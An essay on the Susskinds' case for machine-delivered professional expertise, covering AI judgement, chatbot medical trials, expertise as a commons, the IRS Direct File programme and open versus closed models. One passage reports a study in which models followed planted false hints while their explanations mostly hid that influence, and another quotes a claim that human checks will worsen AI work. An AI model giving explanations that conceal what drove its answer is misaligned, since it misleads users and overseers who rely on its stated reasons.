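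Susskind and Susskind say that in the machine-generated model, machines produce and share expertise "without any human involvement". In their own medical example, a Stanford system for skin cancer compares a photograph with 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could expect to see in a lifetime. The system learned for itself how to tell dangerous lesions from harmless ones, but people first had to collect and diagnose cases for it to learn from. Language models also learn from what people have written. A machine can therefore give advice without an expert's involvement while still depending on the earlier work of many experts.

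### Is judgement a response to uncertainty?

The Susskinds think that in many cases a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person can. This is their reply to professionals, who often concede that machines can calculate and search but insist that they cannot exercise judgement. The Susskinds argue that people ask for a professional's judgement when the facts are unclear or they don't know what to make of them. The problem is therefore uncertainty, and the useful question is whether a machine can handle it better than a person. One system has no understanding of law but predicts the decisions of the US Supreme Court as accurately as leading legal scholars, using data from 200 years of cases, with up to 240 variables for each.

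Richard Susskind repeated the argument in September 2026, in the anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*. According to Rose, he says lawyers who raise this objection confuse a process with its outcome, and that asking whether AI can make judgements is like asking whether submarines can swim. He says machines handle uncertainty with "oceans of data", while people rely on "their modest mini-databases of personal experience". He concludes that the objection "falls away". He adds that once systems no longer need human supervision, human checks will be more likely to worsen their work than improve it.

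The argument works well for uncertainty about facts, such as whether a lesion is cancerous or how a court will rule. But professionals also use judgement to decide what ought to happen. The Los Angeles Review of Books gives an example from American health insurance, where regulators must decide how far an insurer may expect patients to travel to see a gastroenterologist. A machine could estimate how many patients would miss appointments under a limit of 25 or 50 miles, and could recommend a limit, perhaps with good arguments. But more data alone cannot settle how many missed appointments are acceptable in return for lower premiums. Similarly, the Supreme Court system can help a litigant decide whether to appeal, but its forecast of a justice's vote cannot help her decide which answer is right.

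### Can the machine explain itself?

In 2017 Greenleaf objected that machine-learning systems found correlations and could not give reasons for their results. He expected people to rely on them where a correct answer was enough, but not where a client needed advice with a justification. He was especially sceptical of what he called the biggest claim in the book, the Susskinds' prediction that people would one day describe a problem in ordinary language and receive a reasoned response, useful advice and polished documents, all to an expert's standard.

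Language models can now take a problem in ordinary language and produce all three, though not always to that standard. They also give reasons when asked, so Greenleaf's objection no longer holds in its original form. It remains doubtful whether those reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 100 medical exam questions to three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly and explained their reasoning. The researchers then blanked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that matched a step in the explanation. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because a question may contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

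Their other main test had more troubling results. When the researchers added a false hint that a particular option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in about half of these cases. A patient who read the explanation would usually not have known what had influenced the answer.

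Richard Susskind told the American Arbitration Association that judges don't fully know how they reach their conclusions either, and often give "ostensible reasons" instead of their actual ones. His interviewer, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, agreed that judges' decisions can be hard to explain.

This is a fair point about judges, but their published reasons are useful even when they leave out what really influenced the decision. The losing side can check the reasons against the law and appeal. A chatbot's reasons can be useful in the same way if the reader can check them. Someone who asks about a cracked foundation can compare the answer with the three time limits in the Act. A patient usually cannot check a diagnosis this way and has to trust that nothing irrelevant influenced it. Greenleaf's objection is therefore best answered, for language models, where readers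 can check the justification themselves.

### What happens when laypeople use chatbots

Even an accurate system may not help someone who doesn't know what to tell it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act out. They randomly assigned each person either a chatbot running on one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source the person would normally use. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in 34.5%. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which discusses the trial, notes that these people did no better than those without a chatbot.

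Those models are now old, and the participants were describing symptoms they did not have. But better medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, since the models already did very well without a layperson involved. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap largely to what users left out or got wrong.

Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, tried to fix this by having the chatbot ask more questions. They randomly assigned 13,917 American Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a system based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four had to ask for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 28% more accurate. In the versions with standard medical questions, the top five possibilities included the health professional's diagnosis about 78%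 of the time. When the model chose its own questions, they included it 72% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The Latent Damage System also asked for the facts it needed.

The researchers then had doctors read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists of likely diagnoses. The system's lists were more accurate, but the doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not ask the patients anything. The researchers also relied on users to report their diagnoses, and only 1,228 did. More importantly, they measured what the system concluded, while Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded after using such a system. A user can receive the right list and still pick the wrong item from it or stay at home when she should go to hospital. The Google study shows how to get better information from patients, but not how well they use the advice.

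*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) addresses that question a little more directly. The researchers offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an assistant that guided them through preparing for a medical appointment. Users of the assistant said more often than chatbot users that they felt prepared and knew what to ask. Clinicians rated the assistant's conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe. But people can feel prepared without getting better care, and the assistant sends them to a professional instead of replacing one.

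Medical training seems to make a large difference. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The Oxford trial used different cases and measures, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the students benefited greatly from using a model while Bean's laypeople did not benefit at all, which suggests that such systems are more useful to para-professionals than to patients who consult them alone.

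### Decisions that machines should not make

The Susskinds do not think machines should do everything they become able to do. American courts already use systems to help judges with parole decisions, and the Susskinds ask whether people would be comfortable with similar systems passing life sentences, or with systems deciding when to turn off life support. They call for more public debate about where to draw the line but do not propose a rule.

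In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pasquale finds this hurried and objects that the Susskinds treat such dilemmas as rare when medicine is full of them. Families and staff in intensive care units often have to weigh a longer life against a better one, with poor information and no agreed measure of success. If Pasquale is right that these decisions are common, the moral limits would cover much ordinary hospital work.

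The limits are also hard to reconcile with Richard Susskind's case against judgement. He says people "don't want doctors, they want health", the same point he makes with his story about the drill. If only results mattered, there would be no reason to stop a machine passing life sentences once its sentences were as good as a judge's. Rose reports that he allows for an exception in criminal law, where society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". Someone facing prison may reasonably want another person to take responsibility for the decision, and so might a tenant facing eviction.

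## Should practical expertise be a commons?

Susskind and Susskind ask two moral questions about technology in the professions: whether a machine should ever pass a life sentence, and who should own and control practical expertise once it is online. They want much of this expertise to be a commons, which anyone may use, and ideally reuse, without charge. The opposite is enclosure, where a private owner controls the expertise and sets the terms on which others use it.

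Their argument has four premises:

1. One person's use of knowledge leaves no less of it for anyone else.
2. It now costs very little to share practical expertise online.
3. Society no longer needs the professions as gatekeepers.
4. People who didn't know what place they would have in society would mostly choose to "liberate" expertise rather than enclose it.

The first premise describes what economists call a "non-rival" good, which one person can use without leaving less for others. A will template is non-rival, but a loaf of bread is not. Greenleaf reports that the book gives knowledge three more properties: it is cumulative (using it tends to produce more of it), digitisable (computers can store and copy it) and non-excludable (it is hard to keep people from using it). The last claim is the weakest. A lawyer can't stop a client from repeating a rule to her neighbour, but a company that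 runs an advice system on its own servers can shut out anyone who does not pay. If nobody could be excluded from using expertise, enclosing it would be impossible and there would be little point in asking who should own it.

The fourth premise comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They would not know whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill, so they could not favour themselves. In the Susskinds' version, someone has to decide who may use legal expertise before learning whether she will be a partner in a law firm or a tenant with an eviction notice.

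The Susskinds accept that private and common ownership of expertise may coexist in the future, and they don't demand that all expertise be free. They say that the shift to a commons will not happen spontaneously. They also fear that large technology companies or internet service providers will replace the professions as gatekeepers, which they call "a significant threat". Their case against gatekeepers would therefore apply to a software company as much as to a bar association. Greenleaf shares their hope but asks when capitalism has ever observed a Rawlsian view of justice.

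### How much expertise is already free

Greenleaf distinguishes between information, general expertise and expertise applied to a single case, and he finds that the tendency towards a commons weakens in that order.

Information is the closest to being a commons. Most countries now publish their legislation and court decisions online, and free services such as AustLII, which Greenleaf co-founded in Australia, collect and link them. Technical standards are an exception. Australian professionals pool their expertise to write them and give the work away, but a commercial publisher then sells them at high prices, which keeps them out of the commons.

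General expertise used to belong mostly to the publishers of textbooks and encyclopedias. As signs of change, Greenleaf points to free peer-reviewed journals, research funders that require free access, and software licences that require anyone who adapts a program to share the result on the same terms. Automation can also produce free substitutes that do part of what paid services do. LawCite, for example, which had indexed more than five million cases and articles by 2017, shows which later cases cite a decision, but not whether those courts followed it.

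Greenleaf saw no such trend for systems that apply expertise to a person's own case. Good tools for building them were free, but communities of volunteers to build and maintain them had not formed. The cost of building and updating such systems, which also held back the legal expert systems of the 1980s, helps explain why. Updating matters because an advice system may give an outdated answer with no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a reader can see that a textbook is ten years old.

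Chatbots have since made applied expertise much easier to get, often for free. But a chatbot that a company owns is not a commons, even if it is free to use. It also still depends on someone to produce new knowledge, as the decline of Stack Overflow suggests.

The benefits of knowledge may be rival even when the knowledge itself is not. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pasquale predicts that someone who sues a large corporation with the help of an app will probably lose to the corporation's human lawyers. He blames inequality in the courts on unequal resources for advocacy, not on a lack of automation. Free legal advice helps a tenant less if her landlord has the same advice and can also pay for more. This limits what a commons can do for people in lawsuits, but not for people filing tax returns or managing asthma, who have no opponent.

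### What professions do besides guard knowledge

Pasquale mainly objects that the Susskinds confuse a profession with the delivery of expertise. He says professions also govern themselves, so that their members work mainly for clients or patients and not for bosses or shareholders. They have the freedom to govern themselves because they must settle conflicts between values. For example, a lawyer has to fight for her client while being honest with the court, and a teacher has to decide whether to spend time on a disruptive pupil or send him out so that the others can learn.

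A searchable archive of expertise would not perform these tasks. But the need for them gives little reason for professions to control who may use their knowledge. In Pasquale's own example, regulators, not doctors, decide how far an insurer may expect patients to travel to a specialist. Someone accountable has to make that decision, but they could do so just as well if everyone had free access to medical expertise.

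Howard Gardner (2016), a Harvard psychologist, worries more about who will replace the professionals. In *Is There a Future for the Professions?*, he defends the ideal of disinterested service, which means acting on a profession's core values without favouring special interests. He argues that no algorithm is purely disinterested, because it reflects the values of the people who write it. He also complains that the Susskinds admit online resources can enable many kinds of offence, but then put the problem "beyond the reach of this book".

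The Susskinds read Gardner's criticisms and visited him at home. Afterwards, in The Good Project's *Revisiting the Arguments of Richard and Daniel Susskind*, he accepted that many people who cannot afford professionals would be better off with the technology. He also agreed that many lawyers and accountants now serve their firms' profits more than their profession's values, which weakens Pasquale's point about bosses and shareholders. He still asked who would own the new systems, what users should do when two systems gave opposite advice, and who would oversee the people overseeing the systems.

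The Susskinds' answer is quasi-trust. In *Richard Susskind Q&A*, Richard Susskind told Lippe that professionals must be trustworthy if people are to rely on them, but that the case for trust is "less compelling" under the six alternative models. Users of those models need confidence that the service is reliable, the sort most people have in a kitchen scale, but not the "utmost duty of good faith" that they expect from a human professional.

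The comparison fails when the provider gains from misleading the user. Under an American programme called Free File, tax software companies let people below an income limit file their federal returns free. TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), notes that some of these companies hid their Free File pages from search engines. Their software could have earned quasi-trust by calculating every return correctly while customers paid for filing they could have had free, which a duty of good faith is meant to prevent.

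Accountability is another difficulty. In Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (2026), the futurologist Rocky Scopelliti points out that a regulator can discipline a lawyer but not an AI system. An English tribunal had recently struck off a registered foreign lawyer for using misleading AI-generated quotations and citations. Regulators can still punish the company behind a system. TIGTA notes that the Federal Trade Commission sanctioned several Free File companies for disclosing taxpayers' information without authorisation. It is less clear whom anyone would punish for a mistake in a will template that volunteers maintain, so in this respect a commons may need more protection for its users than a commercial service does.

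Some judges are more concerned about where future experts will come from. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, told a conference that junior lawyers learn judgement from the mundane work that AI is taking over. A firm that cuts this work may become more productive now but have too few experts in ten years. Lord Sales expects the profession to need fewer lawyers overall, but still to need an "expert cadre" who train partly without AI so that they can check its output. He thinks AI might make the initial decision in planning or welfare cases, with a human court to review it.

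This supports the Susskinds' view of gatekeeping, since a very senior judge is willing to let machines do some of the courts' work. It also shows that society may need to train experts even after it stops needing them as gatekeepers. Richard Susskind would reply that human checks will eventually make good systems worse. If he is right, the cadre will eventually become unnecessary, but only people with its skills could establish when that had happened.

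### A choice with invented numbers

Someone behind the veil of ignorance would want to know whether free access reduces the amount or quality of expertise that people produce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people will each need expert help once, and up-to-date help is worth 10 points, after any fee, to anyone who gets it. When a private owner controls the expertise, 60 of the 100 people can afford help.

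| Arrangement | People helped | Value to each | Average over all 100 | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed | 60 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Commons, quality falls a little | 100 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Commons, quality falls a lot | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Commons, with a tax of 1 point each to maintain quality | 100 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A person who wanted the best average result would choose the commons as long as free help was worth more than 6 points. The threshold is lower when enclosure would serve fewer people, and if only 20 could afford help, it would be 2. The argument for the commons is therefore much stronger for private legal advice, which few people can afford, than for medical care in a country where taxes already pay for everyone's care.

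Rawls thought that people behind the veil would pay most attention to the worst position they might end up in. Such people would choose the commons even if quality fell to 4, because the worst-off person would otherwise get nothing. They would reject it only if free help became so outdated that it did harm, as a will template might after a change in inheritance law. However, Rawls designed the veil for choosing a society's basic principles, and the Susskinds stretch it by applying it to a single good.

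The option in the last row of the table is the most attractive, and it is close to what Greenleaf recommends. He wants governments to help fund the building of expert systems without controlling them, universities to teach students how to build them, and civil society to promote open licences. Without enormous efforts of this kind, he expects most of this expertise to end up with new private owners. The choice behind the veil therefore supports paying experts to produce a commons more than it supports expecting them to contribute for nothing.

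### Direct File

The United States recently tried something like this with tax returns. Direct File was a free website, built and run by the IRS, that helped people with fairly simple finances prepare and file their federal returns. They could also chat online with IRS staff. The site opened as a pilot in 12 states in 2024 and expanded to 25 states in 2025.

TIGTA reports that about 32 million taxpayers were potentially eligible for Direct File in 2025. Only 751,000 registered, and 59% of those did not file through the site, some because they found they were ineligible. The IRS accepted 296,531 Direct File returns, just under 1% of the number potentially eligible. According to Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025), 94% of surveyed users rated it "excellent" or "above average". But the IRS did not survey people who gave up before filing, so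 the survey provides little evidence of why most of them left.

The government suspended Direct File in October 2025. The Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) cited low use and a high cost of at least $41 million, or $138 per accepted return. It preferred Free File, which covers more people and costs the government little. But only about 2.8% of those eligible for Free File used it. Neither service reached many of the people it was meant for, so making expertise free is clearly not enough to get people to use it.

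TIGTA found a lower cost of $16.2 million for the fiscal year through May 2025. The two figures cover different costs, and both leave out some support from other parts of government. TIGTA's breakdown illustrates the economics of a non-rival good. Technology and product development cost $12.7 million, or about $43 per accepted return. If ten times as many people had filed with the same software, that cost per return could have fallen to about $4. Other costs, such as live chat and identity checks, would have risen with the number of users.

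Direct File never had a chance to grow that much. Its managers told TIGTA that a lack of outreach reduced its use, as did news stories in February 2025 that wrongly reported its elimination. *Direct File usage and cost levels*, by the Economic Security Project, which supports the tool, says that the IRS and the Treasury largely abandoned their plans to promote it. In mid-March the team received an order to stop development. Two seasons, the second under these conditions, are a poor test of how many people would eventually have used it.

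Critics of the closure blame the tax software industry. In *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, Moynihan (2026) writes that the official who ordered the closure did so after meeting industry representatives, and that the two largest firms spent more than $7 million on lobbying that year. In *Reviving Direct File*, Smith and Zucker (2026) accuse the administration of undermining the programme from the start. The companies had an obvious interest in the closure, but the timing and the money do not prove that lobbying caused it.

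Before the suspension, the IRS had published most of the code. Accounting Today's *IRS releases source code for Direct File* explains that the agency wanted to build public trust and let outsiders assess its work, and that a 2024 law required agencies to store such code where others could share it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Government Capacity* states that the code is in the public domain within the United States. Anyone there may copy, change and build on it, which makes it a commons in the full sense.

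A taxpayer still cannot file a return with the published code. Anyone who runs a copy must first become an approved electronic filing provider (Sibayan, 2025, *IRS Issues Direct File Source Code*). The original could also fill in some of a user's wages from IRS records, but an outside copy would not automatically have access to them. The tax rules in the code, which the program represents in a computer-readable form called the Fact Graph, go out of date. *Maintaining Direct File's Fact Graph* (2025) describes the plans of one volunteer group, whose goal was only to keep those rules accurate. An IRS employee told Moynihan that most of the people who built Direct File had quit.

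Direct File closely fits Greenleaf's distinction. The commons remains, since the tax law and the general expertise in the code are still free to read. But the free service that applied that expertise to one person's return is gone, and it was the only part useful to most taxpayers.

### Who controls the strongest AI models

A language model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while developers of closed models keep them private and set the terms on which people can use the models. In late 2026 the strongest models, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed, and the best open-weight models are somewhat behind.

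A company can raise the price of a closed model, stop it from answering certain questions or withdraw it. The Susskinds feared this kind of enclosure. Pasquale calls proprietary systems that outsiders cannot inspect "intellectual feudalism". He was writing about scoring and prediction software, but his complaint that outsiders cannot challenge or correct such systems also applies to closed models.

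AI companies are still weaker gatekeepers than the professions in one respect. A profession can have a legal monopoly, which bars people without a licence from doing its work. AI companies compete with one another, and a user who dislikes one company's terms can switch to another or to an open-weight model.

Open weights are closer to a commons, since a developer cannot take back copies already downloaded. This is a drawback when the model can provide dangerous expertise, such as how to make a poison. Some licences also restrict reuse, and publishing the weights does not reveal the training data. Running a large model costs money, and training a new one costs far more, so most users depend on a few developers for updates, much as Direct File's users depended on the IRS.

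Access to a model also solves only part of the problem. Two of the three models in the Oxford medical trial, Llama 3 and Command R+, had published weights, and laypeople who used them did no better than people without a chatbot. The gap between open and closed models may matter more in a legal dispute. A tenant could use a free model to write her landlord a much better letter than she could alone, and still lose the argument if the landlord pays for a stronger model.
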